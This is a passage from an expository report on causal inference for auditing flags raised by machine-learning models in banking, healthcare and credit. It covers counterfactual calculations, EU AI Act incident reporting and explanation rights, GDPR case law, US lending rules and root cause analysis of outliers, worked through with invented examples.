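# Causal Methods for Reviewing AI Decisions in High-Stakes Domains

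## What it means to ask why a case was flagged

Banks, hospitals, lenders and welfare agencies use machine-learning models to pick out cases that need attention, such as a payment that resembles fraud, a patient who may be deteriorating, an applicant who may not repay, or a benefit claim that looks irregular. A flag is the output that singles out such a case, usually because a score passed a threshold. People then act on the flag by freezing an account, calling a doctor, refusing a loan or stopping a payment. A reviewer (an auditor, a regulator, a court or an internal examiner) may later have to check the decision, and will want to know why the system flagged the case.

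Asking why a case was flagged is asking about causes, and two fields supply methods for answering. Causal inference is the part of statistics that estimates what would change if something else changed, rather than what tends to occur together. Causal interpretability studies a model by changing its inputs or internal states and observing what follows. "Why was this flagged?" combines several questions, which have to be separated before either field is of much use.

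### From event to outcome

A flag comes in the middle of a chain. Something happens (the event), and an organisation's systems record some of it as data. The model turns the data into a score. A threshold that somebody at the organisation chose determines whether the score produces a flag. A person decides what to do about the flag, and the decision has an outcome for the customer, patient or claimant.

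Problems can arise at any step between a customer's behaviour and the flag. A typing error in the record can make a sound model flag a case in which nothing unusual happened. If a manager lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50, some customers will be flagged even though their behaviour, their records and the model have not changed.

A small invented case shows the chain at work. A bank customer travels abroad (V, for voyage). While away she logs in from a foreign address (L) and spends more than usual (M). She also changed her home address recently (K), for reasons unconnected with the trip. Each variable is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. The bank's fraud model takes L, M and K as inputs. Travel is not among them, since no system at the bank records it. The score is

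```
S = 0.10 + 0.40L + 0.30M + 0.05K
```

and the bank freezes any account that scores 0.60 or above. With L = M = K = 1 this customer scores 0.85. The freeze takes hold, and an analyst later decides whether to lift it.

### Three questions in one

Suppose the customer asks the bank why her case was flagged. The bank could explain why the unusual activity happened ("you were abroad") or why the model flagged it ("the model adds 0.40 for a foreign login and 0.30 for high spending"). She may care more about what the flag changed, such as whether her card would have worked at the hotel without it, or whether the analyst would have stopped her payments anyway.

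The causes of any event run back indefinitely, so an explanation has to select among them. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) holds that the relevant causes are those that make the difference between what happened and some alternative that the question implies. For a question about the event, the alternative is an ordinary week in the customer's life. For one about the model, it is the same formula with other inputs. For one about the effect of the flag, it is the same customer in the same foreign city with no flag on her account. The answer to one question can be good when the answer to another is bad. For example, a hospital model may flag a patient for sound reasons, but the flag changes nothing if a nurse has already called the doctor.

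Researchers who explain models face the same split. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines a dispute over Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a model's output among its inputs. One way of computing them describes how the model behaves, while another follows the statistical relationships among the inputs in the data. The paper argues that the choice depends on the application, whereas earlier work had defended one or the other as correct in general. A different method worked better in each of the paper's two real examples, credit risk and biological discovery.

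*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that uses a refused loan as its running example, makes a related distinction between two kinds of "what if" statement, with a separate symbol for each. A counterfactual explanation edits the applicant's inputs until the model's answer changes. A structural counterfactual changes something about the applicant and also changes everything it affects. For the traveller, deleting the foreign login from her inputs gives a score of 0.45, while removing the trip itself gives 0.15.

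### Graphs, equations and interventions

The second figure requires a description of how travel affects the other variables, which a causal graph outlines. Its arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects, and following them never leads back to the starting variable. In the bank's case, the arrows are V → L, V → M, L → S, M → S and K → S, then from the score to the flag, from the flag to the analyst's decision, and from the decision to the outcome. The missing arrows are assumptions too. No arrow joins V to K, because the trip had nothing to do with the change of address, and none runs directly from V to S, because travel affects the score only through the login and the spending.

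A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. In the formal definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, set out, it has four parts: background variables that come from outside the model, the variables that the model explains, a function for each of the latter, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables are often called noise terms. They stand for everything the analyst left out. For the frozen account, one simple version is

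```
V = U_V
L = V × U_L
M = V × U_M
K = U_K
S = 0.10 + 0.40L + 0.30M + 0.05K
F = 1 if S ≥ 0.60, otherwise 0
```

Here F is the flag, U_L is 1 for a customer who opens her banking app when she is away, and U_M is 1 for a customer who spends heavily when she is away. The multiplication rests on the strong assumption that nobody logs in from abroad or spends heavily without travelling.

Travel in this model is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither causes the other. *Causality Learning* (Xu, Duong and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which age affects both whether a patient receives a drug and how likely the patient is to recover. A raw comparison of treated and untreated patients therefore mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age.

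An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the equations, this means replacing that variable's equation with a constant. The notation is do(L = 1), which differs from observing L = 1. Suppose one customer in ten is abroad in a given week, and half of those abroad spend heavily, whether or not they log in. Among customers with a foreign login, half show high spending, because all of them are travellers. But if the bank's engineers routed every customer's login through a foreign server, 5 per cent of customers would show high spending, the same as before. So P(M = 1 | L = 1) is 0.50 and P(M = 1 | do(L = 1)) is 0.05. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) adopts the definition that one variable has a causal effect on another if setting it to two different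 values gives two different distributions for the other. By that definition, the foreign login has no effect on spending.

### Why prediction is not enough

A fraud model can predict well without settling any of this. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) adds that even when the analyst has the true causal function, another function may predict better, because the available measurements represent the underlying quantities imperfectly. Predictive success is therefore weak evidence that a model has the causes right.

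A thief with the customer's card and password would produce the same L = 1 and M = 1 as a holiday, and the same score, so the score cannot explain the event. It also cannot show how the model reached it, because a different formula, 0.10 + 0.05L + 0.30M + 0.40K, also gives this customer 0.85, mostly because of her change of address. Nor does the accuracy of the prediction establish whether the flag had an effect. A prediction can be correct even if the flag did nothing, and it can look false because the flag worked, as when the doctor comes and treats the patient and the predicted decline never occurs.

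Bareinboim and colleagues built a numerical example in which patients who take a drug are more likely to survive, but giving it to everyone would lower survival. A quarter of the patients in an imaginary population have a natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension appears only in resistant patients, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug when they find hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Survival is 74 per cent among patients who took the drug and 32 per cent among those who did not. But only 25 per cent would survive if everyone had to take it, against 40 per cent if no one could. The drug looks beneficial in the records because doctors gave it mainly to resistant patients. A reviewer who compares flagged with unflagged patients risks the opposite error, because alerts go to sicker patients, who will die more often even where the alerts save lives.

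More data of the same kind would not help. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) argues that every causal conclusion drawn from observation depends on some causal assumption that cannot be tested with observational data. Statistical methods alone cannot detect or correct confounding; someone has to judge what causes what before an adjustment makes sense. He notes that the influence of a causal assumption stays substantial at any sample size, unlike that of prior beliefs in a Bayesian analysis, which tends to fade as the sample grows.

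Bareinboim and colleagues proved a similar result about Pearl's hierarchy, which orders questions in three levels: what one can expect after seeing something (association), what would happen if one did something (intervention), and what would have happened in this same case had something been different (counterfactual). They showed that for almost all structural causal models, information from a lower level does not determine the answers at a higher one. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception, though exceptions exist, such as models where one variable copies another. Causal inference is still possible, but the theorem implies that the analyst must add assumptions to the data, typically in the form of a causal graph. With enough assumptions, a causal quantity may be identifiable, which means that the data and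 assumptions together determine a single value for it.

### Computing a counterfactual

Most questions a reviewer has about a single case are counterfactual. Courts ask this kind of question when they ask whether a harm would have occurred but for someone's act. The standard procedure for answering them has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. They apply to the traveller's case as follows.

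1. Infer the noise terms from the case. She travelled, so U_V = 1. Since L = V × U_L and both V and L are 1, U_L must be 1, and by the same reasoning U_M = 1. Her change of address gives U_K = 1.
2. Change the variable. Strike out V = U_V and write V = 0. Leave every other equation and every noise term alone.
3. Recompute. Now L = 0 × 1 = 0 and M = 0 × 1 = 0, while K stays at 1. The score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the bank leaves her account open.

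Travel therefore caused the freeze, in the sense that the freeze would not have happened without it. An account of the model alone would list the login, the spending and the address, but not the travel.

The average effect of an intervention cannot replace inferring the noise terms, because it ignores what the reviewer knows about the particular case. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) illustrates this with a fire that needs both a match and oxygen. Suppose one fair coin decides whether a match is struck and another decides whether oxygen is present. If we strike a match in a room chosen at random, a fire starts half the time. In a room without a fire, three possibilities are equally likely: neither, oxygen only, or match only. Striking a match would start a fire only in the room with oxygen and no match, so the probability is one third. If the two coins always land alike, a room without a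 fire has no oxygen either, so the probability is zero, though the average effect of striking a match is still one half.

Inferring the noise is also the most fragile step of the procedure. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) describes it as the computationally hardest step, an inverse problem that works backwards from what happened to its unobserved causes, and one that assumes observations rich enough to reveal the noise. The traveller's case was easy because of the equations used. Suppose instead that a customer who stays at home still has a 5 per cent chance of a foreign login, because somebody has her password, and a 20 per cent chance of high spending, because she is buying furniture. L is now 1 if she travels or if U_L is 1, and M works likewise. Her trip would have produced the login and the spending in any event, so the record no longer reveals U_L or U_M, and they keep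 their prior probabilities. If they are independent, the score without travel is 0.15 with probability 0.76, 0.45 with probability 0.19, 0.55 with probability 0.04 and 0.85 with probability 0.01. The bank would still have frozen the account one time in a hundred. If a thief with her password would always have spent heavily as well, that becomes five in a hundred. The recorded facts are the same in all these versions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, makes the general point that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the model, including exactly how the noise enters.

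They depend on the graph as well. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example modelled on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority scores people for fraud. Income, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 0.5 plus 0.2 for locals plus a noise term. Bob is local and has an income of 0.9, so his noise term is 0.2, and if he were an immigrant his income would have been 0.7. An auditor can feed that altered record to the model and see whether Bob's fraud score changes. But the 0.7 depends on the arrow from nationality to income and on the equation attached to it.

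Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 different graphs, and several may fit the same data equally well. Valério and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating 1,000 artificial records with one sensitive attribute and two other features, then running a search algorithm on 100 resamplings of the training data. Without outside knowledge, the search produced 327 candidate graphs. The researchers then added one constraint of their own, that neither feature can cause the sensitive attribute, and the number fell to 109. The average variance of a person's counterfactual score across the graphs fell by about 95% for a logistic regression, from 0.0126 to 0.0006, but only by about a third for a random forest, from 0.0277 to 0.0183.

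The wording of the question is also ambiguous. "Had there been no foreign login" can mean that something blocked the login while the trip went ahead, which gives a score of 0.45. This is the interventional reading, and the three steps above implement it by keeping the background conditions as they were and overriding one of the causal laws. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops the alternative, which keeps the laws intact and changes the background conditions. Perhaps there was no login because she never left home, in which case the score is 0.15. Both readings occur in ordinary speech, so a reviewer who asks a bank this question should specify which one they mean.

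### What a reviewer can run again

The links of the chain differ greatly in how far anyone can test them after the fact.

| Link | The frozen account | Can a reviewer run it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The customer travels | No |
| Recorded data | L = 1, M = 1, K = 1 | Partly, if the raw logs survive |
| Score | 0.85 | Yes, with the model and its inputs |
| Threshold and flag | 0.85 is above 0.60 | Yes |
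| Human decision | An analyst keeps or lifts the freeze | Only as a new decision by someone who may know more |
| Outcome | Her card fails abroad, or a thief gets nothing | No |

A replay runs a recorded decision again with one element changed and the rest held fixed. Replaying the model's part takes little effort if the reviewer can query the model, because it can be run on any input, including combinations that would rarely occur in life. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) compares four established approaches to dividing a score among inputs and finds that all of them require this access. Without it, a reviewer has only the data and the past scores, which can show associations but not causes. Even with access, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most published methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference population, and they become causal only under assumptions that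 their users rarely state.

Events in the world cannot be rerun to see what would have happened otherwise. In an example from Ganguly and colleagues, a patient either receives chemotherapy or does not. The effect on that patient is the difference between the outcomes with and without treatment, but only one of those outcomes occurs. Statisticians instead estimate the average effect over many people, ideally after assigning the treatment at random. A bank could do the same by leaving some high-scoring accounts unfrozen, which would give good evidence about freezes in general but much weaker evidence about any one customer. Pearl's explanation is that no death can be "tested twice, with and without treatment". If equal shares of the treated and untreated die, the treatment may have done nothing, or it may have killed some patients and saved as many others.

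The 0.15 for the traveller depends on both sorts of evidence. Anyone with the bank's formula can confirm that L = 0, M = 0 and K = 1 produce it. But the formula can't establish that she would have had no foreign login and no high spending if she had been at home. That is a claim about her life, and to support it a reviewer needs her spending in other weeks, her login history and perhaps an airline booking. Replaying the model provides no evidence for this claim.

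## What auditors and regulators have to establish about causes

The traveller's score of 0.15 depended on both a replay of the bank's formula and facts about her life. Legal duties differ in which of these kinds of evidence they require. A lender can usually work out what counted against an applicant from its own model. But showing that a wrong flag harmed a patient requires some account of what the doctor would have done without it.

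Several of these duties come from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on welfare benefits. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The Act calls whoever develops a system its "provider" and whoever uses it its "deployer".

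### Whether a malfunction caused the harm

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A provider therefore has to form a view about causation before it knows whether it must report.

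Under paragraph 13 of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, a malfunction is a cause if "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". This is the but-for test used in negligence law. The phrase "in its concrete form" seems to cover a patient who would have died a month later anyway, since that later death would have been a different harm.

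A parenthetical after the definition relaxes it, so it is enough if the harm would have been "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to occur. Statisticians call the chance that the harm would not have occurred the probability of necessity. "More probable" suggests a chance above one half, while "reasonably likely" could mean something lower. The Commission doesn't give a number for either phrase.

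In an invented hospital case, a model scores a patient with a dangerous infection at 0.35 because its software misread the unit of a laboratory result. With the right unit the score would have been 0.72, above the hospital's threshold of 0.60 for flagging a patient. The doctor sends her home and she suffers organ damage. A replay can confirm the 0.72, but the provider would also have to estimate how often doctors act on such flags and how often prompt treatment would have prevented the damage. Suppose doctors at this hospital act on 80 per cent of flags, and prompt treatment would have spared 70 per cent of the patients who suffer this damage untreated. If the two are independent, and nobody would have treated her without a flag, the chance that a correct score would have prevented the harm is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the malfunction passes the "more probable" test. If doctors act on only 60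 per cent of flags, the chance is 0.42 and the same malfunction fails the test.

The answer also depends on what the malfunctioning system is compared with. The European Commission's draft wording describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to maintain the performance stated in the technical documentation. The comparison is therefore with a system that works properly, rather than with a hospital that has no system. A provider could argue that its product made no difference because the doctor might also have missed the infection without any model, but the draft wording gives that argument little support.

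It is less clear how to treat errors that the provider predicted. If the documentation states that a model misses one patient in ten, a missed patient is consistent with the stated performance. Yet the Commission lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, and does not exclude those within the documented error rate. If every miss counts as a malfunction, a reviewer will ask about this one patient, but if only departures from the stated performance count, the reviewer first needs the error rate over many patients.

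### Causes that pass through a doctor or a lender

Most flags do harm only through someone's response to them, and the European Commission counts these indirect effects. In one of its examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable, and the lender therefore refuses a loan. Both examples assume the hardest part of the causal claim. The first assumes that the doctor would have identified the condition without the wrong classification, and the second that the lender would have approved the loan if the score had been better.

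Under paragraph 14, causation should count only where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident did not result from users' unexpected errors. A doctor who trusts a wrong score is probably making a foreseeable mistake, but ignoring an alarming scan because the score was low is harder to classify. Both cases can satisfy the but-for test, so the provider's duty to report may depend on how the authority classifies the doctor's conduct.

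The examples also cover more than the reporting duty does. A single wrongly refused loan may not count as a serious incident, because the Commission would have providers report only breaches that interfere with fundamental rights significantly and on a large scale. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, so many hospital errors would go through the reporting system for devices instead.

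Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes that each incident arises from one system and one occurrence. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. The objection is sound within its scope. The but-for test has a related weakness, since it can fail to identify any contributor as a cause when each alone would have been enough to produce the incident.

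Providers have little time to establish causes before they report. According to the European Commission, they must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, so in practice it will contain a plausible causal account written before the investigation that could support or refute it.

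The but-for definition is still the European Commission's proposal, and its wording may change. The notice that accompanied the draft guidance, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), invited comments until 7 November 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to the summer of 2026, the Commission had not published the final guidance. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, also still lists it as a draft.

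### Keeping the system as it was

Replaying a decision does not help auditors find its cause if the provider has already repaired the model. Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Once it has told them, it can still fix a dangerous fault.

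The European Commission reads "altering" broadly, to include software updates and new configurations of components involved in the incident, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. In the hospital case, correcting the unit conversion would protect the next patient but destroy the evidence of why this one scored 0.35. Investigators could test the same hypothesis by running a copy of the old version with the laboratory value corrected, which would leave the original unchanged. The original threshold should also be preserved, because an investigator who finds it set to 0.50 cannot tell from the system alone that it was 0.60 when the patient was scored.

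### What different data would have changed

People affected by a decision have their own rights to an explanation, which raise a narrower causal question. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet judged her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. She asked the agency how it had reached that result.

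The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible to the person who receives it. The Court suggested that the national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

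The bank could comply by giving the traveller three short statements. Without the foreign login, her score would have been 0.45 and her account would have stayed open. Without the high spending, it would have been 0.55, with the same result. Without the change of address, it would have been 0.80, and the bank would have frozen the account anyway. She would learn more from these statements than from the formula, and the bank can check each one by running the model.

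They are counterfactual explanations, however, and the Court referred only to the personal data that the agency took into account, so the bank could satisfy this standard without mentioning the trip. The judgment also does not settle which variations a company must report. If the bank's threshold were 0.40, removing any single item would leave the account frozen, and the customer would learn what mattered only from a statement about the login and the spending together. With hundreds of inputs, a company has wide discretion over which changes to mention.

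The right recognized in the judgment covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. However, the Court had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. A reviewer may therefore see the formula even if the customer does not.

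### The role of the system in a person's decision

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a human makes with a model's help. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the decision's main elements.

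A score's "role" in a decision can mean its place in the procedure or its effect on the outcome. Suppose a loan officer refuses an application after seeing a low score, three payslips and a record of a missed payment. The lender can use its manual to describe the procedure, in which the officer received the score first and had authority to depart from it. To explain the score's effect, the lender has to state whether the officer would have approved the same file with a better score. That requires evidence about the officer, such as how the same person decided similar files with different scores. If officers follow the score in 98 cases out of 100, describing it as "one factor among several" is accurate about the procedure but misleading about the cause.

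Article 86 does not specify which reading is right, what evidence a deployer must have, or how soon it must answer. It also does not require the deployer to say what would have changed if the data had been different. A court could adopt that idea from the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, but that judgment interpreted a provision with different wording, and Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right.

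The AI Act Service Desk's text also limits the right in Article 86 to systems listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness but excepts those used to detect financial fraud, so the traveller could not use the right to ask about her frozen account. Applicants for loans and welfare benefits could use it. Most patients could not, because a hospital model is usually high-risk as a medical device under Annex I, although Annex III does list the triage of emergency patients.

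### When the AI Act's duties begin

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed much of the high-risk regime. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists among its reasons that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. The delay covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main obligations of providers and deployers. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

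The amendment did not postpone Article 73 or Article 86. Both are in Chapter IX, which is not on the list of delayed provisions, so they have formally applied since the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026.

Published accounts differ on whether the two articles have any effect yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* dates the reporting duty to 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 for both that duty and the rules on classification. The argument for the later dates is that both articles concern "high-risk" systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply.

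A transitional rule strengthens that case. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III's date of application only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system now in use until at least December 2027, and after that until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The opposing argument is that the legislature chose which chapters to delay and did not delay Chapter IX. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a borrower who wants an explanation in late 2026 has a firmer basis in the GDPR than in the Act.

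### When a court presumes the link

An injured patient who sues has a harder task than a provider who reports, because she must prove her case from outside the company that built the system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must still prove the damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but a court must presume the link in two situations.

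A presumption of causation arises when the claimant has established the defect and her damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. In the hospital case, she would show that the software misread laboratory units and that untreated infections of this sort typically damage organs. She would not have to show what her own doctor would have done. Evidence of a general tendency is enough here to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, although it cannot normally settle a single case. The manufacturer can then try to show that she would have suffered the damage even without the defect.

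The other presumption is for cases where the claimant faces excessive difficulties, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. The legislators had in mind, among other difficulties, having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant then has to show only that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, depending on which she cannot prove. The directive attaches no number to "likely", but the word must mean less than the country's ordinary standard of proof, or the presumption would add nothing. The presumption can therefore lower the standard a lot where judges normally require near certainty, but very little where they already decide on the balance of probabilities.

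A company that ignores an order to disclose evidence faces a different presumption, that its product was defective. This presumption alone does not establish that the defect caused the harm.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which requires the claimant to prove the causal link without these presumptions. The new rules cover death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. They do not cover purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. A patient can therefore rely on the presumptions, but someone who lost money through a refused loan or a frozen account cannot.

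### The reasons that US lenders must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. The lender can include them in its notice or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, so it does not depend on agency guidance such as the 67 documents that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew in May 2025.

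The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for lenders to choose the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. The two methods can select different reasons, as an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 80 shows.

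| Factor | This applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Repayment history | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 82 | 100 |

Her main weakness is income under the first method, where she is 15 points short, and length of residence under the second, where she is 20 points short. With only three factors, the lender could list them all. But the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so on a scorecard with thirty factors, the choice of method can determine which ones the applicant hears about.

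Both methods attribute the refusal by dividing the applicant's shortfall among the factors, relative to a chosen group. Neither tests whether a factor was a but-for cause. If this applicant's income had earned the 35 points of the first comparison group, her total would have been 75 and the lender would still have refused her. The commentary also accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice can simply state "length of residence" as the reason. An applicant can therefore receive a lawful notice and still not know what would have changed the decision, which is the information that the Court of Justice singled out in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

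### What bank supervisors ask of a model's documentation

US bank supervisors ask about the model in general. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that was their reference text for more than a decade. They asked banks to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its operation, limitations and key assumptions. They also asked for validation by people independent of the developers, including checks of the model's conceptual soundness, continuing monitoring, and a comparison of its outputs with actual outcomes. Such guidance does not have the force of a statute, and supervisors can replace it without legislation, so an auditor in late 2026 has to check which text applied when the bank validated the model.

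In one of the recommended checks, the validator runs a small causal experiment by changing an input slightly and observing how the output responds. This shows how the model behaves, and good documentation makes it much easier to replay a single case. The comparison with outcomes is harder to interpret because freezing an account can prevent fraud and make a correct warning look like a false alarm, unless the bank has left some high-scoring accounts open for comparison.

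## Tracing a flagged event back to its origin in the data

Root cause analysis searches the records of a flagged event for the variable where the abnormality first entered the system. A bank can use it to investigate why the customer logged in from abroad and spent so much, which replaying the fraud model does not explain. In *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019) proposed a version that much later work builds on. Their method needs a causal graph that includes the root cause, past records that show how each variable normally behaves, and the values of all the variables in the flagged case.

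### Unusual in itself, or unusual given its causes

Outlier detectors measure unusualness on many different scales, so Janzing and colleagues convert it to a probability. The outlier score of a value x is the negative logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme:

```
S(x) = −log P{ τ(X) ≥ τ(x) }
```

The function τ measures extremeness, for example as distance from the expected value. With natural logarithms, a value scores 4.6 if one record in a hundred would be at least as extreme, and 13.8 if one in a million would be.

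A variable with a high score may simply have inherited its extreme value from something upstream. The conditional score therefore compares the value with what an analyst would expect given the variable's parents, which are its direct causes in the graph:

```
S(x_j | pa_j) = −log P{ τ(X_j) ≥ τ(x_j) | PA_j = pa_j }
```

Suppose deposits into one account (X1) influence transfers to a second account (X2), which in turn influence cash withdrawals from it (X3). Each figure is a departure from its usual level, and each variable adds standard normal noise to the one before:

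```
X1 = N1
X2 = X1 + N2
X3 = X2 + N3
```

In one case the noise terms are 0.2, 5.0 and −0.2, and the bank flags the withdrawals. The withdrawals have a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73, so their value of 5.0 lies 2.89 standard deviations from zero. Values at least that extreme have a probability of 0.0039, which gives a score of 5.55.

| Variable | Noise | Value | Score on its own | Score given its parent |
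|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, deposits | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| X2, transfers | 5.0 | 5.2 | 8.35 | 14.37 |
| X3, withdrawals | −0.2 | 5.0 | 5.55 | 0.17 |

The withdrawals are ordinary given the transfers, though they look suspicious on their own. The abnormality began with the transfers, where far more money moved than expected from the deposits.

In this case the largest ordinary score also picks out the transfers, but that rule can fail. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, X is standard normal and Y equals X plus standard normal noise. An experimenter sets X to 2 and the noise happens to be 1, so Y is 3. Y's ordinary score is 3.4 and X's is 3.1, so the rule would select Y. But noise of that size or larger occurs about one time in three, so Y's conditional score is only 1.1.

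To compare the conditional score with the ordinary one, Janzing and colleagues generated artificial graphs with 18 variables, gave each variable a 15 per cent chance of a disturbance, and tried to recover the disturbed ones. Across 190 graphs, the conditional score did better at every strength of disturbance. They also used real daily flows from a gauging station in northern England, just below the meeting point of three rivers. On 16 March 2019 the flow there was 9.58 standard deviations from its mean, but only 2.39 from the value that the upstream flows implied. This example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because nobody knows the true root causes of the river flows. Janzing and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to define those causes without the conditional score.

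### Dividing the score among the variables

Conditional scores show where a surprise occurred, but not how much of the flagged value's score it accounts for. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, developed the method of dividing up the score that most later papers start from. They first recover each noise term from the record, which is possible only if the equations can be solved for the noise. They then calculate q(K), the probability of an outcome at least as extreme as the observed one if the noise terms in a set K kept their actual values and the rest took ordinary random ones.

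In the payment chain, q is 0.0039 if no term keeps its value and 0.50 if only the transfer noise does, about 128 times higher. But suppose the other two terms already have their actual values. Then q is 0.0000006 without the transfer noise and 1 with it, a factor of 1.7 million. The effect of a noise term thus depends on the order in which the analyst restores the terms. Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging over all the orders. The share of noise term j among n terms is

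```
φ(j) = Σ_K  1 / ( n × C(n−1, |K|) )  ×  log[ q(K ∪ {j}) / q(K) ]
```

where the sum runs over every set K that leaves out j, |K| is the number of terms in K, and C(n−1, |K|) counts the sets of that size. The shares always add up to the flagged value's score. Here they are −1.51 for the deposits, 8.73 for the transfers and −1.67 for the withdrawals, which make 5.55. The negative shares arise because the deposit and withdrawal noise were both close to zero, and typical random values would have made an extreme total more likely.

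One term in this sum is also the answer to the but-for question. If the transfers had been ordinary given the deposits, and the other noise terms had stayed the same, the chance of withdrawals at least as extreme as those observed would have been about six in ten million.

The shares describe how much each variable contributed to Y being at least as large as it was, but they are easy to misread as fractions of the amount. Suppose Y equals 10X plus noise, and both X and the noise are 2, so that Y is 22. X supplied 20 of the 22, yet the two shares are equal, because replacing either term with an ordinary one will usually bring Y below 22. Budhathoki and colleagues note that X would receive a larger share if slightly smaller values of Y counted as the same event. They did not adopt that definition because someone would then have to choose how much smaller, and they expect the mismatch to fade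 quickly as the number of variables grows. A reviewer who reads that a variable contributed "50 per cent" should still ask what event the percentage refers to.

### When the graph comes from accounting formulae

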